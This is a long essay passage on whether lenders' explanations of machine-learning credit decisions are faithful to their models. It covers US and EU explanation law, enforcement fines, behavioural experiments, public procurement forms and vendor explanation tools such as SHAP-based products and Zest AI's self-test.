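In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an applicant to send a notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or explains how to get them. Federal law gives rejected job applicants no comparable general right.

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021), whose writers included staff of a credit card company and of AI vendors, explains that the notice must accurately describe the features the lender actually considered. The notice need not say how or why a feature counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if applicants can't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

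In the postcode case, the lender would therefore have to cite the applicant's neighbourhood. Leaving postcode off the list of printable reasons and citing income instead would be illegal, even if a respected explanation method produced the income score.

Regulation B leaves the method to the lender, but its commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for people who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. These invented figures show that the two can disagree:

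| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 32 |

The applicant scored 15 points lower on income and 20 points lower on credit history than people who barely passed, so credit history is the main reason for the denial. The gaps are 25 and 22 points when the comparison is with all applicants, which makes income the main reason. Both reasons are faithful to the scorecard, and Regulation B allows the lender to give either one.

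A neural network doesn't award separate points for income, so the lender needs a method such as SHAP to score each factor before it can rank them. Regulation B allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two examples, but that test gives little guidance when there is no scorecard to compare with. The 2021 article warns that retraining a model on new data can change the reasons it produces for the same applicant, and that this inconsistency could lead to legal trouble. It recommends that lenders test whether their explanations are stable. But a stable explanation can still be wrong, because a method may make the same mistake every time.

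The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse a poor notice by arguing that its model is too complicated. The Court of Justice later said something similar about the GDPR. The CFPB also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to "validate the accuracy" of the approximations. It didn't say how to do this, or how accurate an approximation had to be.

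In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute did not change, so giving a false reason remains illegal. But a compliance officer who wants money to test an explanation tool can no longer cite a current CFPB document stating that the lender must be able to validate it.

Bank supervisors are separately concerned with whether models work. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance asking banks to have their models tested by people independent of the developers. Such a review could reasonably cover an explanation tool, but it gives the applicant no rights. Reviewers may also look at the wrong explanations. According to the 2021 article, lenders often document global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all customers, to satisfy model-risk standards, while the notices depend on local explanations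 of single decisions. A bank could therefore show its examiners an accurate global explanation and still send applicants notices with false reasons.

States can add their own requirements. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

### What does a false explanation cost?

| Law | Who explains to whom | Must the explanation be true? | Who can check | Main penalties |
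|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Lender or credit agency to the person assessed | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and compensation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to applicant | Not stated, but probably | National authorities and courts | Set by each country |
| AI Act, Article 13 (postponed) | Vendor to buyer | The instructions must be correct | Market surveillance authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |
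| AI Act, Article 86 | Buyer to affected person | Not stated, but probably | Market surveillance authorities | Mostly set by each country |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to applicant | Yes | Federal regulators and courts | Actual damages, and punitive damages of up to $10,000 for one person or $500,000 for a class action |

The maximum fines are large, but authorities have imposed much smaller ones over explanations. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit rating and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined another financial company nearly €500,000 after it automatically rejected creditworthy card applicants and did not properly explain the decisions when they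 asked.

Both companies failed to give an adequate explanation, and an authority can see that by reading the correspondence. Neither authority had to show that a stated reason was false, which would have required testing the model. If the Berlin bank had given its customer a specific, believable but false reason, he might never have complained.

In the earlier example, a lender saves $60,000 by choosing an unfaithful tool. If the only consequence were a fine the size of Berlin's, and a euro were worth a dollar, the faithful tool would be worth buying only if the lender expected at least a 20% chance of being caught (60/300). That threshold would be 12% if the only consequence were a US class action ending in the maximum punitive damages, and 0.3% if it were a GDPR fine of €20 million. Legal costs and lost business would lower the first two thresholds, but the lender's decision still depends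 heavily on whether anyone is likely to test its explanations.

American lenders might also defend a wrong reason from an explanation tool as an inadvertent error. Regulation B excuses such errors in a notice, including calculation mistakes and computer malfunctions, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. The defence should be weak if the tool worked as designed and the lender never tested it, because the fault would then be in the choice of method. But a lender with impressive charts on file could still claim to have had procedures.

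Regulators have occasionally looked at how lenders choose the reasons they give. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had told some credit card lenders to test the methods they use to choose the reasons in their notices, so an official check on accuracy is possible. But regulators usually share such findings with the lender privately, so other lenders have less to fear from them than from a public fine.

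Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Automated Decision-Making*, had volunteers use their GDPR rights to ask 26 insurers in five European countries how they set premiums. The responses had shortcomings and omissions. The volunteers had no access to the pricing models, so the study couldn't test whether the insurers' explanations were faithful. The study also predates the 2025 judgment, so insurers may answer differently now.

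### Is the right to an explanation a fiction?

Górski argues that explanation rights have become a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply formally and consumers gain nothing. He mainly objects that explanation methods were built for developers, and he cites research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret text that an explanation tool had highlighted. He also notes that the outputs aren't always faithful to the model. A consumer who receives a list of weights may therefore be unable to use it, and could be misled if they believe it.

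Górski would have lenders give justifications instead of technical explanations. He draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to set out the facts and the law in a judgment, he says, not to report which neurons fired during the trial. A bank should likewise give applicants a reasoned case for its decision that they can understand and contest.

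A justification can be entirely unfaithful. Górski describes it as external and persuasive, and "income too low" could be an excellent justification for a refusal that the model based on postcode. The comparison with judges also has a weakness, because a higher court can overturn a judge's decision if the written reasons are bad. If an applicant disproves the bank's justification, the bank can produce another one while the model goes on rejecting people by postcode. A justification would help if the bank had to reverse its decision whenever the stated reasons failed. Even then, the applicant would need to know what the model did to detect discrimination.

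Babic and Cohen make a different objection in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). According to Nicholson Price's review in the legal journal Jotwell, they call post-hoc explanations "insincere" because the explanations offer possible reasons for a system's decision, with no guarantee that these are the actual ones. A simpler algorithm produces the explanation because the real system is too complicated to understand. The two are bound to differ, so people who want the real reason get only a plausible approximation. Using an imaginary law school's admissions system as an example, Babic and Cohen argue that rejected applicants can't tell from such an explanation what to change, and that nobody can use it to find out whether the admissions rule is racist or sexist.

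They also expect this to damage trust, because applicants who compare their explanations may find that the school seems to have applied different rules to them. Such differences would be a useful warning sign of unfaithful explanations but not proof, since a complicated model can actually rely on different inputs for different people.

Babic and Cohen show that post-hoc explanations can be wrong, but not that any particular one is. "Income too low" and "postcode" might both come from post-hoc tools, and rerunning the application with each detail changed would show which was true. So the lack of a guarantee is a reason to test explanations and reject tools that fail. Babic and Cohen would use interpretable models where fair procedure matters most, and would accept some opaque systems, including many in medicine, if those systems perform better.

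*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with the needs of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concludes that current methods don't fully meet those needs, especially on correctness and on estimating confidence in an explanation. If that is right, a lender that relies on a standard tool alone can't be sure it is complying with the law.

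The 2025 judgment, which Górski doesn't discuss, already requires much of what he wants. The explanation must be understandable, help the person contest the decision, and describe what the company actually did. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the same standard should apply to Article 86 of the AI Act, which also uses the word "meaningful". That reading seems sensible, though the Court hasn't yet ruled on it.

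This right has real content, but its enforcement has sometimes been a fiction. CK received information that appeared to contradict the decision about her, and the city of Vienna still accepted that the agency had done its duty. This resembles the deference to grievance procedures that Edelman and colleagues found in American employment cases. CK could see that something was wrong because she was refused despite a good score. If the agency had sent her a low score and a believable reason for it, she would have had nothing to show a court.

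BEUC warns that Article 86 could become a "purely formal obligation" without clear guidelines. It recommends that people ask for an explanation, then complain to a market surveillance authority if the explanation "reveals or suggests" a breach. This would work against a company that refuses to answer or admits to using something it shouldn't, but it would rarely catch one that gives a plausible false reason, because that explanation wouldn't suggest a breach. To find such cases, an authority would have to test explanations against the model without waiting for a complaint.

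## Do buyers check the explanations they pay for?

A lender already runs the model, so it can rerun applications to test its explanations without waiting for a regulator. It is hard to say whether lenders do this, because researchers seldom get to watch a company choose or use an explanation tool. They have instead run experiments with paid online participants, interviewed data scientists, and studied the forms that public bodies send to vendors. The results suggest that people often skip explanations that could be awkward, and that few professionals who use explanations test them.

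### Loan officers who skip the explanation

The most direct evidence comes from *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Harvard Business School. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and some of their answers decided real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online.

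*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study in which each participant compared two unemployed borrowers and saw basic details such as their income, race and gender. An AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it.

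Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. One group received a fixed $0.50, and the other received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that the second group was more eager to see predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations.

These participants seem to have been specifically avoiding news that the AI used race or gender. Chan's (2025) registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, gave some of them a hint that the AI might use demographics and others a hint that it might use financial factors. The effect of the bonus faded when the explanation sounded purely financial. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail (in the plan, whether their phone numbers were odd or even). If participants had simply found explanations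 dull, they would have skipped them at similar rates in all these conditions.

The participants had a reason to avoid the explanations. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both borrowers, from roughly 18% to 26%. Reading one could therefore lead them to risk their bonus, and by not opening it they could follow the AI with a clearer conscience.

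Other participants disapproved. They could pay a small amount to cut the bonuses of people who had followed a biased recommendation, and they took away 13.3% of those people's earnings. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn about the bias. A rejected applicant can't punish a loan officer this way, because the refusal letter doesn't show whether anyone opened the explanation.

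The study measured demand for explanations, not for faithful explanations specifically. The plan included three versions of the explanation: a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk, the same account with SHAP scores for financial factors, and one with SHAP scores for race and gender as well. Participants could decide whether to look, but they couldn't choose between versions or ask whether the scores were faithful. A lender that must send reasons to applicants can't skip the explanation, but it could buy a tool that never mentions race. Chan's results make it plausible that lenders would be tempted to do this, but the experiment didn't give participants that option.

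The participants also weren't procurement staff, and they had only a dollar at stake. A real loan officer has a supervisor and may worry about discrimination law, which could make them more careful. They may also have a much larger bonus at stake. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often bank employees read explanations. The difference between the two bonus groups is more informative because Chan assigned people to them at random.

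### Paying less for a more useful explanation

A second experiment removed the moral conflict and measured how much people would pay for an explanation when they only wanted to make a correct prediction. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the plan for the experiment, called for 1,000 participants. The AI had labelled a past loan applicant high-risk, and participants had to guess whether the applicant had repaid. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

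The bidding used a standard method that sets the price by random draw. Participants who bid at least that price paid it and received the explanation, and the others got nothing. Because a higher bid never raised the price, the best strategy was to bid exactly what the explanation was worth to the participant.

Participants bid once and then learned from a free private note that the applicant's two-year gap in employment had been for an accredited training course. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. Participants needed the explanation to know whether the gap was the main reason for the label. If it was, the label was probably misleading; otherwise, the note hardly mattered.

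A made-up example shows how much the note should raise the value of the explanation. Suppose a correct guess pays $1 and there is an even chance that the gap drove the label. If it did, the applicant repaid with 80% probability. If it didn't, the applicant defaulted with 90% probability. A participant with only the note should guess "default" and will be right 55% of the time (½ × 20% + ½ × 90%). A participant who also has the explanation can guess "repaid" in the first case and "default" in the second, and will be right 85% of the time, so the explanation is worth 30 cents. Before the note arrived, the explanation would not have improved accuracy, because the participant would have guessed "default" with or without it.

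In the experiment, bids fell by 25.6% after the note. Chan attributes this to participants not thinking through how the two pieces of information would work together. When participants received guidance on that point, their bids rose by 23.7% instead. All participants made their first bid without the note, so some of the fall might come from losing interest in a repeated task. But boredom can't explain the whole fall, because the participants with guidance repeated the task too.

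The explanation is worth the 30 cents only if it is true. If the tool named the employment gap at random, the participant would be right 55% of the time, the same as with the note alone, and the explanation would be worthless. A buyer who doesn't see how a true explanation would help has little reason to pay to test whether an explanation is true, even if that buyer is a hospital or an engineering team with nothing to hide.

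### How data scientists choose between explanations

Even data scientists, who are familiar with the methods and can often query the model, may struggle to check explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which showed that data scientists understood the leading interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Also in 2020, Bhatt and colleagues surveyed the uses of explanations for single predictions. Neither study looked at what people do when two methods explain the same output differently.

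Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That is a reasonable judgment about the model, but it doesn't show which explanation describes the model correctly.

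The researchers then measured the disagreement themselves, using six methods on several models. Their simplest measure compares the k most important features in two explanations:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

This can make methods look more consistent than they are. One of the datasets had only seven features, so with k = 5 any two lists had to share at least three, and the score could not fall below 0.6. Stricter measures also depend on the order of the features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed more closely on photographs, where their rankings of image regions had a correlation of about 0.9.

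In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for a model that predicted criminal risk scores. If they thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. They chose the SHAP explanation in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the one from a method called Gradient × Input in only 7%. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, which is a preference for plausibility. Participants had only the charts, so they couldn't have tested the model.

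Their answers about their own jobs are therefore more useful. Fourteen said they had seen such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement or had the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules or no solution, but that is 12 people out of 14, and the study is from early 2022. The study shows that some professionals had no test, but not how common this is now.

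Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Employees had to justify AI decisions that they often did not fully understand, and they rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. If loan officers also change the AI's explanations, an applicant might hear an unfaithful reason even when the tool produced a faithful one.

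### What do buyers ask vendors for?

A buyer without the staff to test explanations could require the vendor to test them. Public bodies publish some of the forms and contract terms they use to buy AI, so anyone can see what they require of vendors.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, one of the most widely used forms in American state and local government, has 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The one on explanations, as it appears in Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* and in ICMA's *AI FactSheet* (2025), begins "How does the AI system explain its predictions?" The rest of the question covers whether experts, users and affected people can understand the outcomes, but not whether the explanations are faithful. The vendor in the postcode case could truthfully answer that its tool uses SHAP and gives reasons in plain English.

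Vendors often leave out even more basic information. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and found that 21 reported no performance results, although the form asks for them. Eighteen of those mentioned a performance metric but gave no figure. The study didn't score the answers about explanations, but a vendor that doesn't report how accurate its predictions are seems unlikely to volunteer a test of its explanations.

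Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 vendors and public employees to find out why the answers were so thin. Vendors worried that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests, and many saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't have the information. Some buyers weren't interested in the details. A city finance specialist said, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works", and wanted to know whether it solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

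Cities may also be unable to test a product, even by rerunning a single case, before they commit to it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that cities had to sign contracts before they could access AI systems behind a vendor's paywall.

Some forms require more detail about explanations. A template from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics has a required section on explanations for systems in its second and third tiers. It distinguishes global explanations, which describe the factors that matter most overall, from explanations of individual outputs. That would at least prevent a vendor from giving only a global explanation.

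The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public buyers terms they can attach to a contract. These terms require the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output. The specific measures go in an annex, which the Commission left blank for the buyer to fill in.

The clauses do contain a duty to help explain individual decisions, but it is optional. A buyer that includes it in full can demand the technical information needed to explain a particular output. The vendor must also help give affected people "the opportunity to verify" how the system produced that output. The Vienna judges asked about a similar right in CK's case, but the Court of Justice did not include it in its answer. A public body could therefore give people more by contract than the Court has so far given them under the GDPR.

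The clauses do not specifically require a faithfulness test. The vendor must test whether its system complies with the contract, using metrics and thresholds set in advance, so if the buyer wrote a minimum faithfulness score into the blank annex, the vendor would presumably have to test for it. The buyer may also order an audit once a year. It must pay the auditor, and it must also pay the vendor a reasonable fee unless the audit finds that the vendor broke the terms.

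In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells called the original 2023 version of the clauses "an empty regulatory shell". Sanchez-Graells argued that only a few skilled and well-funded buyers could fill in the annexes properly, and that they would probably have written similar terms anyway. Everyone else would copy a technical standard or accept the vendor's terms. After the 2025 revision, Sanchez-Graells concluded in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the content had hardly changed. This criticism seems right about faithfulness, because a buyer would think to address unfaithful explanations in the annex only if it already knew about the problem.

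Private companies may be borrowing these terms, which IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes as quickly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. Under another set of model clauses, from the Society for Computers and Law, the vendor promises that its system is transparent and interpretable "so far as is possible". Sanchez-Graells, in *More model contractual AI clauses*, sees that qualification as a potential problem. A vendor could argue that it kept its promise because a faithful explanation of its neural network was not possible.

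There is little evidence about actual purchases. A template doesn't show what a buyer and vendor agreed, and a public tender may require more than the template does. Banks rarely publish the questionnaires they send to vendors. Supervisors have long expected American banks to have their models tested independently, so some banks may well ask for fidelity results in private. Public documents don't show how many do, or whether any bank has rejected a tool because its explanations failed.

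### Which test could a contract require?

Even a buyer that wants to test explanations for faithfulness has to choose a test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these tests, sufficiency, keeps only the inputs that the explanation cites and checks whether the output stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes.

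Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only the missed payment passes the sufficiency test, because a missed payment is enough for a refusal. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because without the missed payment the model would still refuse the applicant for the bankruptcy. A vendor that chooses the test can therefore decide whether this explanation passes.

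Shanklin and colleagues give another example that matters for adverse action notices. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor. If the notice has room for two reasons, it will list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

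They argue that whoever chooses a test should state what it compares and justify that choice by the purpose of the explanation. For adverse action notices, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line, since the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short. They don't conclude that lenders should always rank reasons by what happens when one factor changes. In the bankruptcy example, changing either factor alone makes no difference, so that rule would give neither factor any credit.

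A buyer can catch the worst explanations without settling these questions. In the postcode case, "income too low" fails both tests because the model would approve a low earner from another postcode and would still refuse this applicant with a higher income. A contract could require vendors to report both results on a sample of the buyer's own cases, and leave the harder disagreements to the buyer's staff.

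## What do vendors promise about their explanations?

On their sales pages, vendors promise trust, compliance and occasionally faithful explanations. Their technical manuals, written for engineers, describe many of the explanations as approximations that depend on the buyer's settings. A manager who reads only the sales page will miss these caveats, though neither kind of document can show how well a tool works. Zest AI, which builds credit models for lenders, has published a test of its own explanations, but without the figures a buyer would most need.

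### Sales pages and manuals

Google Cloud's *Explainable AI*, the sales page for the company's explanation service, offers to "grow end-user trust" with "human-interpretable explanations". An unfaithful explanation could also be easy to interpret and increase trust. Lakshmanan (2021), then a director at Google Cloud, made the stronger claim in *Why you need to explain machine learning models* that explanation tools for X-rays can "highlight the pixels that were used to get the diagnosis".

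In *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, Google Cloud warns that the product's scores only approximate Shapley values and "could change dramatically" if the user asks for a better approximation. One of the two image methods, XRAI, groups pixels into regions and produces smoother, more readable heat maps, but Google says it doesn't work well on X-rays. For those it recommends integrated gradients, whose finer output is harder to interpret. A hospital that chose the method whose heat maps its doctors found clearest could choose the wrong one for its X-rays.

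Google also warns that the scores depend on the baseline, which is the example the tool compares each case with. Buyers who bring their own model can choose the baseline. Suppose a lender's model takes 50 points off an applicant's score for living in certain postcodes and 10 points for a short credit history, and one applicant loses points for both. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, the tool attributes 50 of the lost points to postcode and 10 to credit history. But if the baseline applicant lives in one of those postcodes and doesn't have a short credit history, postcode scores zero, and the chart shows credit history as the only reason.

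More precise scores also cost more to compute. For tabular data, Google's tool switches the applicant's values in one at a time, in many random orders, and averages how much each one changes the output. More orders give a better approximation but take more computing time. Google doesn't charge separately for explanations, but it bills for computing time, so a lender that doesn't care about precision has a small reason to use fewer orders.

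Fiddler AI sells software for monitoring models. Its *Explainable AI with AI Observability* promises buyers that they can bring in models from any platform and "gain faithful explanations". Fiddler's manual describes its SHAP scores as approximations and lists other methods that buyers can choose. One of these, zero-reset, sets a single input to zero and records how much the output changes. If an applicant had both a bankruptcy and a missed payment, and either was enough for a refusal, zero-reset would give both a score of zero. So how faithful the explanations are depends partly on which method the buyer picks.

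H2O.ai sells Driverless AI, which builds models automatically. The product's sales page, *H2O Driverless AI*, offers "a reason code for every single prediction" and documentation "in the format a model risk team expects". H2O says these tasks used to be bottlenecks for data scientists, but each one "is now a checkbox". Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanation laws have prompted companies to market "half-baked" tools, and that AI governance could turn into "box-ticking".

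H2O is unusually frank in its manual, however. *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) explains that the reason codes come from a variant of LIME called K-LIME. It sorts the training cases into clusters and fits one linear formula to each, so everyone in a cluster gets reasons from the same formula. Another feature draws a decision tree that imitates the whole model, though there are "few guarantees" that it does so accurately. The software shows users how closely each imitation matches the real model's outputs, which gives them some warning when the match is poor.

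Hall and colleagues also suggest comparing the tree with domain knowledge and "reasonable expectations". This is a sensible way to look for flaws in the model if the tree is faithful, but an unfaithful tree can look reasonable when the model isn't. Hall and colleagues argue that approximate explanations of an accurate model can be more useful than exact explanations of a crude one. This may well be true for an analyst studying why people default, but a lender writing an adverse action notice needs to know which factors determined the output of the model it used.

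Some commercial explanation products are mostly repackaged free software. AWS's *Model Explainability* lists "meeting regulatory requirements" among the uses of explanations from Amazon SageMaker Clarify. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* tells users to install the free SHAP library instead, because it is "the same engine Clarify uses". It covers how to log the resulting explanations for governance, but not how to test whether they are faithful to the model.

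American law requires accurate reasons for credit decisions, and vendors compete over whose explanations are better. Equifax (2018) launched its NeuroDecision system as the "first regulatory-compliant machine learning credit scoring system". In another press release, Equifax said that competitors "often rely on proxy or on-average explanations" that could harm consumers. Equifax (2025) describes its reason codes as "logical and actionable", but a false reason can also fit that description. An applicant given the reason "income too low" would find it logical and know what to change, even if the score was low for a different reason.

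Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) presents results on prediction and explainability from a Spanish regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under official supervision. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper for lenders, makes the most detailed case for a vendor's own method.

| Product | Method | Compliance claim | Published faithfulness test | Disclaimer or caveat |
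|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients, XRAI | Simpler model governance | None in the product guides | Scores can change greatly with the settings |
| AWS, SageMaker Clarify | SHAP | Helps to meet regulatory requirements | None in the overview | None in the overview |
| Fiddler AI | SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods | Helps buyers avoid fines | None in the sales page or manual | Only approximate if the buyer doesn't upload the model |
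| *H2O Driverless AI* | K-LIME, Shapley values, imitation trees | Documents ready for model-risk reviewers | None, but the software reports how well its imitations fit | "Few guarantees" that the tree matches the model |
| Equifax, NeuroDecision | Patented neural network with reason codes | "Regulatory-compliant" | Explainability results from the Spanish sandbox | None in the 2025 announcement |
| Zest AI | Proprietary extensions of SHAP | Accurate reasons under Regulation B | The company's own test on one model | None in the white paper |

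### Zest AI's case against other methods

Zest AI calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning models. It says that less accurate methods have probably led lenders to send applicants false reasons.

Zest AI criticises "drop one", which removes a single variable and measures how much the score changes, for missing interactions between variables. The example of the applicant with a bankruptcy and a missed payment shows that this objection is right. Zest AI also criticises LIME for approximating a curve with straight lines, a weakness that LIME's inventors acknowledged.

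Zest AI overstates its case when it says its own methods analyse the model directly and don't approximate it. For neural networks, it uses integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the applicant. In practice, software has to approximate this sum with a limited number of steps. For decision trees, an algorithm can calculate Shapley values exactly, but under one definition even exact values gave income some of the credit in the postcode example. Zest AI's extensions of SHAP are proprietary, and the white paper doesn't specify which definition they use.

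The white paper is also inconsistent about human intuition. It supports its claim that Shapley methods are accurate by quoting Lundberg and Lee's finding that they have "better consistency with human intuition" than earlier methods, though this is evidence of plausibility. A few pages later, Zest AI warns that relying on intuition to validate algorithms is "dangerous and misleading".

Zest AI also argues, against supporters of interpretable models, that lenders use computers and post-hoc calculations to get reasons even from simple models. This is partly true, since a lender with a scorecard still has to compare the applicant's points with some average. But the calculation uses the model's own points, and anyone with the scorecard can repeat it. Zest AI adds that simpler models are less accurate and therefore shut out creditworthy people. It reports that switching to machine learning has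 in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing risk. The company sells such models, and the white paper gives no data to support this figure.

### What did Zest AI's experiment measure?

Zest AI took part in a study by the research nonprofit FinRegLab (2023) and Stanford University, and adapted its test from that study. The company illustrates the test with an imaginary applicant, Marie, whose predicted chance of default is 58%. The top reason in her refusal letter, "Recent Delinquencies", covers three variables, which count her late payments in the last 30 days (5), 60 days (7) and 90 days (10).

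The tester replaces those three values with an approved borrower's and leaves the rest of Marie's file unchanged. With no late payments, her predicted chance of default falls to 27%. The tester then repeats this with values from other approved borrowers and averages the results. The reason passes if Marie's score consistently improves and "Recent Delinquencies" consistently drops out of her top five reasons.

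Zest AI ran the test on a real underwriting model it developed and reported averages for eight reasons. Swapping in approved borrowers' values improved scores by 15% (for past-due collection accounts) to 53% (for credit limits). The reasons fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking.

This test could catch serious errors, such as "income too low" in the postcode case. Changing related variables together is also better than changing them one at a time, because late payments in the last 30 days usually count in the 60-day and 90-day totals too.

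However, the white paper doesn't report how many applicants Zest AI tested or how many of their reasons passed. If 80 applicants improved by 30% and 20 got worse by 20%, the average improvement would be 20%, but one applicant in five would have received a reason that failed the test.

The results also don't establish that the letters gave the principal reasons, which the law requires. Approved borrowers tend to have better values than rejected applicants on most factors in a credit model, so swapping in their values will often improve the score whichever factor the tester picks. Zest AI would need to run the same swap on factors that the letters left out and show that those swaps helped less.

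The fall in rank is weaker evidence than the change in the score. Zest AI's own explanation method produces the ranking, so only the change in the score tests the explanation against the model. A tool could rank factors without using the model at all, by how far the applicant falls short of approved borrowers. Swapping in approved borrowers' values would close the gap, so the factor would fall in that tool's ranking too.

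Zest AI didn't run the same test on "drop one" or LIME either, so its experiment can't show that its method is better. In an earlier opinion article in American Banker, the company had criticised "drop one" for testing situations that "would never happen in the real world". Marie's altered file may describe such a situation, since it shows no late payments in the last 90 days but keeps any overdue debts recorded elsewhere. This weakens the company's objection to "drop one", though it doesn't invalidate the test.

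A lender considering Zest AI could ask for the missing pass rate on a random sample of letters, and for the missing results for unlisted reasons and for a rival method. The company says the model-risk document it prepares for each client includes evidence of accuracy, so some lenders may already have more information than the public does. A vendor's own test can be sound, but the vendor chooses the model, the test and which results to publish.

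### Who is in a position to test?

A bank that uses Google's or H2O's software to explain its own model can test the explanations itself by altering applications and rerunning the model. A lender that buys a finished credit model might receive only a score and a list of reasons, and would then need the vendor to run the test. Equifax's patents disclose its general method, but an outsider would still need the trained model to test a particular reason.

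Sometimes the buyer doesn't share its model with the explanation vendor. Fiddler AI's *Surrogate Models* tells customers who "don't want to or cannot upload" their model that Fiddler can build a substitute and provide "approximate explanations". The monitoring company Arize also offers to train a second model on the predictions of the customer's model and calculate SHAP values for the second model.

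A substitute can imitate the real model well and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose the lender in the postcode case leaves postcodes out of the data it sends. With the proportions used earlier (half of applicants have low incomes, and 80% of those live in the refused postcodes), a substitute that refuses every low earner would agree with the real model on 80% of applicants. SHAP would correctly report that the substitute relies on income, even though the real model relies on postcodes. Arize's *Explainability FAQ* recommends sending at least 1,000 rows of data to make the scores more reliable, but more rows wouldn't reveal the role of postcodes if the data still left them out.

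Some software licences also include DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's permission. The clauses are named after a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. If an explanation tool's licence had such a clause, a bank that found the tool's explanations unfaithful could switch tools, but it could not publish its results to warn other banks without the vendor's permission.

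### Who answers for a wrong reason?

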